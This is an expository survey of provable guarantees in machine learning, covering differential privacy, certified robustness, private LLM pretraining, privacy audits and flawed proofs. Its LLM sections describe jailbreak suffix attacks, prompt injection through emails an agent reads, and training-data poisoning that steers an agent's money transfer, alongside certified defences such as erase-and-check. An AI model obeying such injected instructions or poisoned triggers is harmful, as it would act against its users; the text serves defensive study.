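*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) repeated the comparison on two networks with several noise levels and clipping thresholds. On one network, the ordinary model withstood projected gradient descent better than every private model, but on the other, some private models seemed at least as robust as the ordinary one. With strong noise and a clipping threshold of 10, the attack's success rate levelled off below 100% after about ten steps.

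That plateau was a possible sign of gradient masking, where an attack that follows gradients fails because the gradients are useless, even though adversarial examples are close by. Boenisch and colleagues therefore also used an attack that needs only the model's labels and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. They concluded that the private models were not more robust than the non-private ones. Adversarial examples made for non-private models also fooled private models more often than examples made for private models fooled non-private ones.

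Zhang and Bu dispute that private training must make models less robust. In *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022), they report that private models trained with a small clipping threshold and a large learning rate can be as robust as non-private ones, and sometimes more so. The settings that gave the best accuracy did not give the best robustness.

This seems to contradict Tursynbek and colleagues, who found that clipping gradients to smaller values made models less robust when the noise stayed the same. But both of the earlier studies kept the learning rate at 0.05 on MNIST. Clipping shortens each training step, so a smaller threshold needs a larger learning rate to make the same progress. Some of the less robust models may not have finished training. All of this evidence comes from attacks rather than certificates.

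### DP-CERT

*Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) measured the certified robustness of well-trained private models by applying randomised smoothing to them. DP-SGD sometimes did better than ordinary training. On MNIST with smoothing noise of σ = 0.5, smoothing certified 50.0% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 with DP-SGD, compared with 31.8% without privacy. But smoothing worked poorly on both kinds of model, because neither had learned to classify noisy images.

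DP-SGD also learns less from unusual images, because clipping shortens their large gradients. Wu and colleagues found that the private model's loss on MNIST was still very sensitive to small changes in some test images, but barely changed for most others.

The usual remedy is to train on noisy copies, but each copy carries information about the original image. Suppose training uses an image and four noisy copies, and clips their five gradients separately. The image can then contribute up to 5C to a step, so the same guarantee needs five times as much noise. DP-CERT avoids this cost by averaging before clipping:

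1. Make K noisy copies of each image in the batch and keep the original.
2. Compute the gradient for each of the K + 1 versions.
3. Average these gradients and clip the average to length C.
4. Add the clipped averages for all images, then add the usual DP-SGD noise.

Each image still contributes at most C, however many copies are used, so the privacy accounting does not change. The copies only add computing time, and a few were enough in the experiments. Smoothing the finished model is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee for the training data either.

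The table gives results for σ = 0.25. All private models have ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Accuracy is measured on unattacked images without smoothing, and the average radius counts misclassified images as having radius zero.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy, % | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy at r = 0.25, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1 | 0.581 | 83.6 |
| MNIST | DP-SGD | 98.1 | 0.606 | 88.3 |
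| MNIST | DP-CERT | 98.1 | 0.735 | 95.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.3 | 0.359 | 55.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | DP-SGD | 85.9 | 0.343 | 53.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | DP-CERT | 84.8 | 0.545 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.055 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | DP-SGD | 89.7 | 0.023 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | DP-CERT | 87.6 | 0.246 | 41.8 |

Compared with DP-SGD, training on noisy copies therefore raised certified accuracy substantially and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most about two points. With σ = 1 on MNIST, DP-CERT still certified 85.6% of images at this radius, while DP-SGD certified 10.4%, about the same as a classifier that always gives the same answer.

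Wu and colleagues also tried adversarial examples instead of noisy copies, and extra loss terms that encourage stable predictions. The adversarial version reached 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, but it did worse than plain noise at higher σ and took longer to train. They recommend plain Gaussian noise for training from scratch and a stability term for fine-tuning.

Private training still lowers certified accuracy. The 2019 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, trained without privacy, certified 61% of CIFAR-10 images at the same radius. The comparison even favours DP-CERT, because its CIFAR-10 network started from a model pretrained on ImageNet. The privacy guarantee covers only the CIFAR-10 images, not the pretraining data.

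Training with ε = 3 at δ = 10⁻⁵ probably protects against membership attacks much better than ε alone implies, which is a success rate of up to 95%. If the full privacy curve is close to Gaussian, as is often the case for DP-SGD, the guarantee corresponds to μ ≈ 0.72, which caps the success rate at 64%. By comparison, the attack on the non-private robust CIFAR-10 model succeeded 76% of the time.

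### Earlier systems with more complicated noise

Phan and co-authors had already combined the two guarantees in 2019 with Secure-SGD, which Wu and colleagues call the first framework with this aim. It uses PixelDP to certify robustness and a mechanism that adds different amounts of Gaussian noise to different gradient coordinates.

The noise for privacy and the noise for robustness must each match the sensitivity of their own computation, even if both are Gaussian. DP-CERT sets the two noise levels separately, so a developer can change the smoothing noise σ at test time without recalculating the privacy parameter ε.

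In 2020 Phan and co-authors proposed StoBatch, which adds noise to a training objective. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, uses this objective to reconstruct the training images privately. A second network then trains adversarially on the reconstructions. If the reconstructions are private, computing adversarial examples from them alone is post-processing and causes no further privacy loss. But the second network never trains on the original images, and the autoencoder is an additional component to train.

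At the same ε, DP-CERT's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was up to 2.5 times that of the best earlier system, TransDenoiser (2022). TransDenoiser had itself beaten both of Phan's methods. Wu and colleagues took the earlier scores from the TransDenoiser paper instead of running those systems again. DP-CERT used a smaller pretrained network, so the difference does not come from a larger model.

### Hiding details of the queried input

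Differential privacy protects the people in the training set, but not the person who uses the finished model. Suppose a health service's model recommends insulin to a user. An acquaintance who sees the recommendation and knows the user's other details may be able to narrow down the user's body mass index.

*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses certified robustness to limit this kind of inference. An input x has (R, α)-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least 1 − α, the model gives the same label to every input within distance R of x. An observer who sees only that label can't tell which of these inputs produced it. Suppose an attacker chooses any x′ within distance R of x, and a coin flip decides whether the attacker sees the label of x or x′. The two labels differ with probability at most α, so the attacker correctly guesses which input was used with probability at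 most (1 + α)/2, or 50.5% at α = 0.01.

If the attacker knows everything except one numerical attribute, such as age, then every value within R of the true one gives the same label. The attacker therefore cannot use the label to narrow down the value within this interval of length 2R, as long as all the values in it are possible. This holds for any valid certificate, and α is zero if the certificate is deterministic.

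In an experiment on 100,000 medical insurance records, the attacker knew everything about a person except their age and saw that the model had labelled them high-risk. The attacker then queried the model with different ages to find the lowest one that would still give this label. Without smoothing, the median interval from that age up to 60 was 23.5 years. Smoothing with σ = 1 and 5,000 noisy copies widened it to 30.0 years but reduced accuracy from 100% to 84.2%. At σ = 0.1, the median certified radius was 5 years, but the measured interval was no wider than without smoothing, since the unsmoothed model already left more uncertainty than the certificate guaranteed.

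Jin and colleagues report that taking more noisy copies improves both privacy and accuracy. Some of the gain in certified radius only reflects a tighter estimate. At σ = 0.1, going from 1,000 to 5,000 copies raised the median radius from 4.15 to 4.97 years without changing the ideal smoothed classifier or what its labels reveal. That increase is almost exactly what the confidence bound allows when every copy receives the same label.

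Smoothing also weakened model inversion, an attack that reconstructs a typical input for a class. The attacker starts with a synthetic face, checks which small changes alter the label, and moves it towards images that the model classifies as the target person. On a classifier of 1,000 people's faces, this succeeded for 73% of targets. Smoothing with σ = 0.05 and 100 noisy copies cut the rate to 21% and kept accuracy at 98.4%. With DP-SGD, reducing the rate to a similar level (17%) lowered accuracy to 61.7%.

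Jin and colleagues' comparison does not show that differential privacy is the weaker defence in general, because their DP-SGD models had ε between 3 million and 115 million, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. The result for smoothing is not a guarantee either, because the system returned a label for every query, even when it could not certify one. They also used the attack's recommended settings, and an attacker who knew about the smoothing might do better by testing larger changes.

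Unlike DP's guarantee for training records, Robust Privacy's guarantee is only as strong as the certificate for the individual input, so an input near a decision boundary may have almost no protection. If the classifier abstains on such an input, the abstention suggests that the input is close to a boundary. The service that runs the model still sees the whole input.

Unlike DP, Robust Privacy has no composition rule that covers an attacker who sends many different queries. Jin and colleagues let an attacker train a copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier on the original's answers. Smoothing made the copy worse, at least partly because it also made the original worse.

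Jin and colleagues leave a formal combination of the two guarantees to future work, but DP-CERT already has both parts, private training and smoothing at test time. Its certified radius for a test image is also a Robust Privacy radius. For at least 41.8% of CIFAR-10 test images, the smoothed model's label therefore does not reveal any change to the image of up to 0.25 in the ℓ2 norm.

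## Guarantees for large language models

A large language model (LLM) writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The guarantees so far mostly concern models whose training records are separate items and whose inputs can change by small amounts. Text is different because one person's details may be spread over many web pages, and a token can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another. Anyone who proves a guarantee for an LLM must therefore first decide what counts as one record or one change.

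### Private pretraining

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, an LLM with 1 billion parameters. Google trained it from scratch with DP-SGD on the 13 trillion tokens it had used for its Gemma 2 models (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). Developers more often apply DP only during fine-tuning, which leaves the pretraining data unprotected.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping threshold C. Over a billion parameters, this noise has a length of about 19,000C, while the sum of the clipped gradients can be up to 518,000C long, so the signal can still be much larger than the noise. With 500 sequences per step, the noise would be almost 40 times longer than the longest possible signal.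 In a Google Research post on the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) therefore advise training a much smaller model with much larger batches than one would use without privacy.

The table gives benchmark scores in per cent. Gemma 3 1B is a non-private model of the same size, and GPT-2 dates from 2019.

| Benchmark | Task | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Hard science questions | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
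| ARC-Easy | Easier science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a passage continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| Social IQa | Social common sense | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The loss is largest on TriviaQA, which fits Feldman's argument that privacy reduces accuracy most on rare examples. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that VaultGemma also generates more false statements. The study had several models write articles from the titles of Wikipedia articles, then checked their claims against the originals. On science topics, the original articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. The figure for GPT-2 was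 39.1%, although Wikipedia's articles on these topics did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, making 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned a fact that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none even at that frequency. These thresholds apply to a small dataset. VaultGemma's very large batches let it learn repeated material at a much lower ε.

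No larger model seems to have replaced VaultGemma as the standard example of private pretraining. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters, but VaultGemma is the only privately pretrained model it names. Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma in their tests of private pretraining, published in September 2026.

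### A sequence is not a person

Suppose a woman's phone number appears on ten web pages, each in a different training sequence. By group privacy, the guarantee for all ten together is only ε = 20 and δ ≈ 0.07. The model could be almost 500 million times as likely to print her number as a model trained without those pages. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that VaultGemma essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in one sequence but can generally supply one that occurs in many.

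Some documents appear up to seven times in the training data, and each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee. For a sequence that appears seven times, the guarantee therefore weakens to ε = 14.

Sinha and colleagues tested memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it produced the next 50. They tried about a million passages and detected no memorisation, even when they allowed up to 10% of the tokens in the output to be wrong. Every non-private Gemma model had memorised a detectable share.

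In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi object that a uniform sample consists mostly of passages that occur once, which models rarely memorise anyway. They ran the same kind of test on 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. Diwan and colleagues had no access to Google's training data, so they could not check how often each passage occurred in it. But the result is compatible with the guarantee, which hardly restricts what a model learns from five or more copies.

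*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) distinguishes three other units of protection: one example, everything one user wrote, and one secret wherever it occurs. User-level protection is common in industry, but a secret can still leak if several people write about it. User-level protection also requires knowing who wrote what, which is rarely possible for web pages. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal add that related texts and multiple contributions per user complicate the accounting. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a unit smaller than a document, a single prompt, so a person who wrote k prompts again has only group privacy.

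### Distance between prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an LLM to answer a request it should refuse. One well-known attack from 2023 appends about 20 tokens of gibberish to the request. Research on images usually studies only small changes because a person wouldn't notice them. That reason doesn't apply here, because a person would notice the gibberish but the attacker doesn't need to hide it.

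Small changes to text are also hard to define. Adding 0.01 to a pixel barely changes the picture, but no token is 0.01 away from "passport". One could measure distance between embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, and look for a Lipschitz certificate. Attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, makes this difficult because it replaces each vector with a weighted average of all the vectors, and the weights also depend on the vectors.

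A stripped-down example with two tokens shows the problem. Let their vectors be single numbers a and b. The new value of a is

(e^(a·a) · a + e^(a·b) · b) / (e^(a·a) + e^(a·b))

At a = 0, the derivative of this with respect to a is 1/2 + b²/4, which is 25.5 for b = 10 and about 2,500 for b = 100, so no single Lipschitz constant works for all inputs. Even with a limit on the size of the vectors, a certificate for text would need a radius large enough to reach the embedding of another token.

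A typical robustness certificate for a large language model covers every prompt that an attacker can make by inserting, deleting or substituting at most a given number of tokens.

### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, the first certified defence against adversarial prompts. It uses a safety filter, a classifier that labels a prompt harmful or safe. Erase-and-check runs this filter on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful.

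Take the request "Explain how to forge a passport", count each word as one token, and suppose an attacker appends three nonsense tokens. With a maximum erase length of three, the procedure checks:

1. The full prompt, with all nine tokens.
2. The prompt without its last token.
3. The prompt without its last two tokens.
4. The prompt without its last three tokens, which is the original request.

If the filter flags the original request, erase-and-check also rejects the attacked prompt, whichever three tokens the attacker chose. The proof requires no search over attacks and no assumption about how the filter works.

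The number of filter runs depends on where the attacker may add tokens, as the table shows. The prompt length in the table includes the attacker's tokens.

| Attacker may add | 9 tokens, erase up to 3 | 100 tokens, erase up to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens at the end | 4 | 21 |
| One block anywhere | 25 | 1,811 |
| Tokens scattered anywhere | 130 | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

Kumar and colleagues built one filter by prompting the LLM Llama 2 and another by fine-tuning DistilBERT, a small text classifier. Llama 2 gave certified detection of 92% of 520 harmful prompts, and erase-and-check accepted 97% of safe prompts when it erased up to 20 tokens from the end. DistilBERT detected all of its 120 harmful test prompts and accepted 98% of safe ones. With only 120 prompts, a true detection rate of 97.5% is also plausible. Checking for one inserted block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt with DistilBERT,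 but checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds.

Erase-and-check guarantees only that adding tokens to a prompt cannot hide anything the filter would otherwise have caught. The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on harmful prompts that no attacker has altered, and the 8% that the Llama 2 filter misses have no certificate. An attacker can also reword the request instead of adding tokens, and the filter may not recognise the new wording.

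One mistaken flag is enough to reject a safe prompt, so adding checks can increase the number of safe prompts rejected. If each of 1,811 checks had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the procedure would reject 84% of safe prompts. Real checks overlap heavily, so the rate is much lower, but the Llama 2 version still lost accuracy faster when it had to check more versions of each prompt.

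### Voting over incomplete prompts

Randomised smoothing also has a version for text. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide a random part of the user's prompt, ask the model whether to refuse, and take a majority vote over many such samples. Suppose the prompt has N tokens, each sample keeps k of them, and the attacker substitutes r. The probability that a sample contains none of the attacker's tokens is

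P₀ = C(N − r, k)/C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. The attacker can affect only the remaining samples, so the winning answer is safe if its share of the vote exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2(1 − P₀).

For N = 50, k = 10 and r = 2, P₀ is about 0.64, so with two possible answers the winner needs more than 86% of the vote. For three substitutions it needs 99.6%, and for four even a unanimous vote is not enough. Keeping fewer tokens would allow more substitutions but give the model less of the prompt to work from.

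Cheng and colleagues state a weaker condition, a lead of more than 1 − 2P₀, which does not guarantee safety. In the example with two substitutions, this threshold is negative, so the condition would certify a vote of 51% to 49% even though the attacker could change up to 36% of the votes. In their experiments on Llama 3, the defence reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, and this result doesn't depend on the condition.

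Some newer guarantees make assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote over the model's responses. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) derives the probability that this defence succeeds, assuming that changing k characters of the attack's gibberish suffix almost always breaks the attack. An attacker could look for a suffix that still works after such changes, which would violate the assumption. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies answers against random changes that preserve a prompt's meaning, but not against changes that an attacker chooses.

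### Prompt injection and poisoned training data

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts a harmful instruction in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. A guarantee that holds only if the attacker controls a few tokens helps little here, because the attacker may have written the whole document. A guarantee based on the number of documents the attacker controls works better. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) describes a 2024 defence by Xiang and co-authors for LLMs that look up documents before answering. The model answers from each document separately, and the defence then combines the answers. If they are combined by simple vote and split eight to two, an attacker who controls any two of the ten documents cannot change the result. This protects answers that several documents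 support independently, but it is less useful to an agent that must act on one particular email.

The strongest recent results against prompt injection come from training and have no certificate, so a better attack could succeed more often than reported. *SecPO* (2026) reports that the most successful of three adaptive attacks worked 13.3% of the time on its model, compared with 94.0% on Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defended model.

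Ghitu and Wicker certify generated text against poisoned training data. They train separate models on separate parts of the data, as in Deep Partition Aggregation, and choose each token by a vote among the models. A certificate for one token applies only if the earlier tokens are unchanged, so a certificate for a whole phrase has to cover every step.

They also distinguish between any change to the output and a specific harmful one. Suppose an agent is about to transfer money, and 60 of 100 models vote for Alice as the recipient, 30 for Bob and 5 for Mallory. The ordinary certificate guarantees that Alice remains the recipient if an attacker alters up to 14 models, because altering 15 could bring Bob level with her. Mallory can overtake Alice only if the attacker alters at least 28, so the certificate against paying Mallory covers up to 27. With this approach, Ghitu and Wicker certified some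 of an agent's tool calls even if an attacker had modified 0.5% of the training data. In practical backdoor tests, voting reduced attack success from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is that all the models have to run whenever the system writes text.

### Generalisation bounds from compression

An LLM's training loss might be low because it has memorised its training text. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, gave the first useful bounds on this effect for pretrained LLMs. Their bounds rely on compression. If K bits are enough to store a model, there are at most 2^K such models, and few of them can fit n independent documents by luck. For a loss between 0 and 1, the generalisation gap is then, with probability at least 1 − α, at most

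√((K · ln 2 + ln(1/α))/(2n))

For a hypothetical 10 million documents and a billion parameters of 16 bits each, this gives 23.5, which is vacuous. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.5, the model would have to fit into about 0.9 megabytes. Lotfi and colleagues compressed models strongly by training only a small number of values and using them to compute changes to all the weights. They also smoothed the predictions somewhat, because the usual loss for text has no upper limit. The method worked for models with nearly a billion parameters, and larger models had better bounds, but the compressed models wrote poor text.

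*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead of documents. If each document in the example has 1,000 tokens, n becomes 10 billion, and a model with 4 bits per parameter has a bound of 0.37. Tokens in a document are not independent, so the proof uses a martingale argument, which compares each token's loss with its expected loss given the preceding text. The bound therefore covers new continuations of the training text rather than entirely new documents. It is non-vacuous even for LLaMA 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that people use in practice.

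### Several guarantees for one model

The papers on VaultGemma, erase-and-check and the LLaMA 2 bound each prove only one guarantee, but some of these guarantees would be straightforward to combine. For example, a developer could put erase-and-check in front of VaultGemma without weakening its privacy guarantee, because the filter would not need VaultGemma's training data. The filter's own training data would need separate protection.

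VaultGemma's privacy guarantee also implies a generalisation bound, at least if its training sequences are independent. Google's ε of 2 compares training with and without one sequence, so ε can be as high as 4 when one sequence is replaced with another. For a loss between 0 and 1, the swapping argument then limits the expected gap to about 0.96, which is almost no restriction. Even this bound doesn't strictly apply, because many of the sequences are pieces or copies of the same documents.

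## Guarantees that failed on inspection

Several published guarantees have failed because the proof describes an algorithm that computes with exact numbers, while people run code on machines that round their results. Others have failed because the proof itself had a gap.

### An audit that refuted a privacy claim

*Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Stevens, Ngong and colleagues, 2022) changed where DP-SGD clips. It clips each layer's inputs to length C₁ and the error signal passed back to the layer to length C₂, so one example contributes at most C₁C₂ to the layer's gradient. The paper's code trained a network to 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with a claimed ε of 0.21 at δ = 10⁻⁵, far better than earlier private methods.

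Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, tested the claim with a privacy audit, which uses membership inference to find a lower bound on ε. The auditor trains many models with one chosen record and many without it, and an attacker guesses which are which. Let TPR be the share of models trained with the record that the attacker labels "member", and FPR the share of the other models that get the same label. Since "the attacker answers member" is an event, the definition of DP requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and therefore

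ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

Tramèr and colleagues made the chosen record by giving an MNIST test image a wrong label and drawing a checkerboard pattern in its corner. They trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus this image, and guessed that a model had been trained on the image whenever its loss on the image was below 2.64. They guessed this correctly for 4,922 models trained with the image and wrongly for 174 trained without it.

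Those counts alone would give ε ≥ 3.3, but they are subject to chance. One lucky detection with no false alarms would give an infinite lower bound on ε. Auditors therefore replace the measured rates with confidence limits. Here the true-positive rate was almost certainly above 4.491% and the false-positive rate below 0.274%, which gives ε > 2.79, about 13 times the claimed value. The chance that this bound is wrong is below one in ten billion. A thousand models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

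The error came from dividing by the batch size twice. The training loss was an average over 4,096 examples, so each example's error signal was already divided by 4,096 before the code clipped it. The code then divided the sensitivity by 4,096 again, so it added only 1/4,096 of the noise required. The proof had the correct sensitivity, C₁C₂. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and set about increasing the noise to match the proof, which lowers accuracy considerably. With the original noise, their privacy formula would give an ε of well over 10,000, so the audit showed that the guarantee was false but did not measure how far the true ε exceeded the claimed one.

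An audit can also estimate the Gaussian parameter μ from the two error rates and then convert it to ε. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reports that audits based on f-DP caught an implementation error that audits of a single (ε, δ) pair missed.

### Shuffled batches and sampled batches

The usual accounting for DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, in which every batch includes each record independently with a fixed probability. Most code instead shuffles the dataset and splits it into equal batches, because variable batch sizes are awkward for software and hardware. Abadi and colleagues mentioned this difference in 2016, and it became common to train with shuffling but report the ε for Poisson sampling.

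Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, proved that the difference can be large. For one pass through the data in 10,000 batches, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. At σ = 1.3, the two values are below 0.031 and above 0.26.

With Poisson sampling, a record has a 37% chance of missing every batch in such a pass, whereas with shuffling it is always in exactly one. An attacker can use the other batches to help work out which one. Suppose the attacker knows that all the other records have the same gradient. Since every batch has the same size, the attacker also knows the gradient sum, before noise, of any batch without the target record, and can look for the batch that deviates.

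Shuffling is never less private than processing the records in a fixed order. In a fixed order, one pass is a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1/σ, which gives ε ≈ 10.997 at σ = 0.5. Anyone who has trained with shuffling can therefore report the fixed-order guarantee, although it may be much weaker than the one they published.

For new models, the fix is to sample batches the way the proof assumes. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) made this practical for large datasets by setting a maximum batch size. The method drops random examples from a sampled batch that is too large and adds dummy examples with zero weight to one that is too small. The privacy accounting needs a small correction for the dropped examples. At the same noise level, models trained this way were about as accurate as models trained with shuffling.

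Audits can also detect the mismatch. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) tested shuffled training against a worst-case attacker and measured more leakage than the reported Poisson guarantee allows.

### Audits from a single training run

Training a large network thousands of times is infeasible. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) introduced a method that needs only one run. The auditor creates many artificial records, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training set. After training, an attacker guesses which canaries went in and may abstain when unsure.

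Under pure ε-DP, each membership guess is right with probability at most 1/(1 + e^−ε), regardless of the other canaries. If 90 of 100 guesses are right, the success probability is at least 0.836 with 95% confidence, so ε is at least 1.6. Even if all 100 were right, the audit would show only that ε is at least 3.5 with the same confidence, which is why these audits need many canaries.

In October 2026, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues showed in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* that many privacy audits overstated the confidence of their results. The auditors tried several thresholds, or several numbers of guesses, and reported the highest lower bound on ε. At 95% confidence, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too high, and picking the highest of many favours the ones that are too high. Without correction, the reported bounds exceeded the true value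 up to four times as often as the stated confidence allows. Nobody had noticed because most audits were so loose that even an inflated bound stayed below the claimed ε. The corrected bounds were 5% to 93% lower than the published ones.

One repair is to choose the threshold on separate data, as Tramèr and colleagues had done. They discarded all the models they used to select the image and the threshold. Another repair is to set a list of thresholds in advance and divide the allowed error among them. With 20 thresholds, each bound must then hold with 99.75% confidence instead of 95%. Audits with many independent runs can also use an inequality that covers every threshold at once, but one-run audits cannot, because all their scores come from the same model.

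Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) use no thresholds in *Let's Ask Gauss*. Their auditor sees the noisy gradient at every training step and adds up how far these gradients point in each canary's direction. The totals for included and excluded canaries form two approximate bell curves, and the distance between the curves gives the bound on ε. The researchers planted three errors in a DP-SGD program with a claimed ε of 8 and compared their audit with the 2023 method and a 2025 refinement by Mahloujifar and co-authors. An audit detects an error if its bound exceeds 8.

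| Program | True ε | 2023 method | 2025 refinement | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the clipping threshold | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps as accounted for | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the sampling rate accounted for | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The new audit caught all three errors, but its confidence level depends on the scores following bell curves, an assumption the older methods don't need. It also requires access to the training process, which an outsider who receives only the finished model doesn't have.

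A low bound may also depend more on the canaries than on the training. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested a defence that filtered out about 75% of 500 mislabelled canaries, and the one-run bound on ε fell substantially. Real records that look more ordinary might pass such a filter.

### Noise tuned to the test image

Lyu and colleagues discuss two smoothing methods from 2022, one by Alfarra and co-authors and the other by Hong and co-authors. Both methods tuned the noise level σ to each test image and then applied the usual radius formula, which is valid only when σ is fixed.

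A made-up classifier for one-pixel images shows how this fails. It labels inputs between 0.2 and 0.4 "dog" and all others "cat". If the tuning rule sets σ = 0.5 for the input 0, about 87% of the noisy copies are labelled "cat", and the formula certifies a radius of 0.56. If the rule also sets σ = 0.1 for the input 0.3, 68% of that input's noisy copies are labelled "dog". The label has changed well inside the certified radius, although each vote was correct for the σ used.

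Lyu and colleagues credit Súkeník and co-authors with pointing out the problem in 2021. Súkeník and co-authors also proposed a sound alternative, which sets σ according to the input's distance from the training data, but it improved certification only slightly. Alfarra and co-authors also had a sound version, but it must store every example it has seen. Lyu and colleagues' composition argument is a more general repair, but it requires the tuning step to be noisy.

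### A sensitivity that did not grow

A proof that certifies a model against R poisoned records has to bound how far all R together can move the summed gradient. According to *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, an earlier certificate for DP-SGD by Liu and co-authors relied on a theorem that wrongly assumed the sum moves by at most 1 (in units of the clipping threshold) when up to R records change. Clipping guarantees this only for a single record, and R records can move the sum by R.

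The corrected bound divides the noise level σ by R, the number of records the attacker controls. It treats each step as a Gaussian mechanism with noise σ/R that uses the attacker's records with probability 1 − (1 − γ)^R, where γ is the chance that a batch includes any given record. With σ = 3, γ = 0.00256 and R = 10, the noise is 0.3 instead of 3, and the probability is about 0.025.

This repair is valid but pessimistic, because it assumes that a batch with any of the attacker's records contains all ten, while about 99% of such batches contain only one. The paper's own certificate, based on privacy profiles, avoids most of this pessimism by using the exact probability of each number of poisoned records in a batch.

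### Rounding

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. In exact arithmetic, (1 + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 and 1 + (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) both equal 1, but a single-precision program returns 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

Rounding can stop added noise from providing differential privacy. Suppose a noise generator produces only multiples of 0.02, and the true answer is 0.00 for one dataset and 0.01 for its neighbour. The second decimal digit of the published value is then even for the first dataset and odd for the second, so a single output identifies the dataset, however large the noise. Floating-point numbers are less evenly spaced, but some outputs may still be possible for only one of the two datasets. The fix is to round the true answer to a fixed grid, then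 add noise that takes values only on that grid with exactly known probabilities. The sensitivity must account for this rounding.

Smoothing has the same weakness. Its theorem covers every base classifier, including one that uses the last digits of a noisy image to identify the original. Such a classifier could output "cat" on every noisy copy of x and "dog" on every noisy copy of a neighbour, and the unanimous vote at x would then produce a false certified radius. An ordinary network is unlikely to behave like this, but the certificate is supposed to hold for any classifier. Putting the images and the noise on a common grid also fixes this problem, if the certificate accounts for the difference between the grid noise and a true Gaussian.

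A Lipschitz certificate can fail if its constant is slightly too small. Power iteration, the usual way to compute a layer's norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Rounding errors in the scores can also inflate the margin between the top class and the runner-up. A sound program rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down, and subtracts the largest possible rounding error from the margin.

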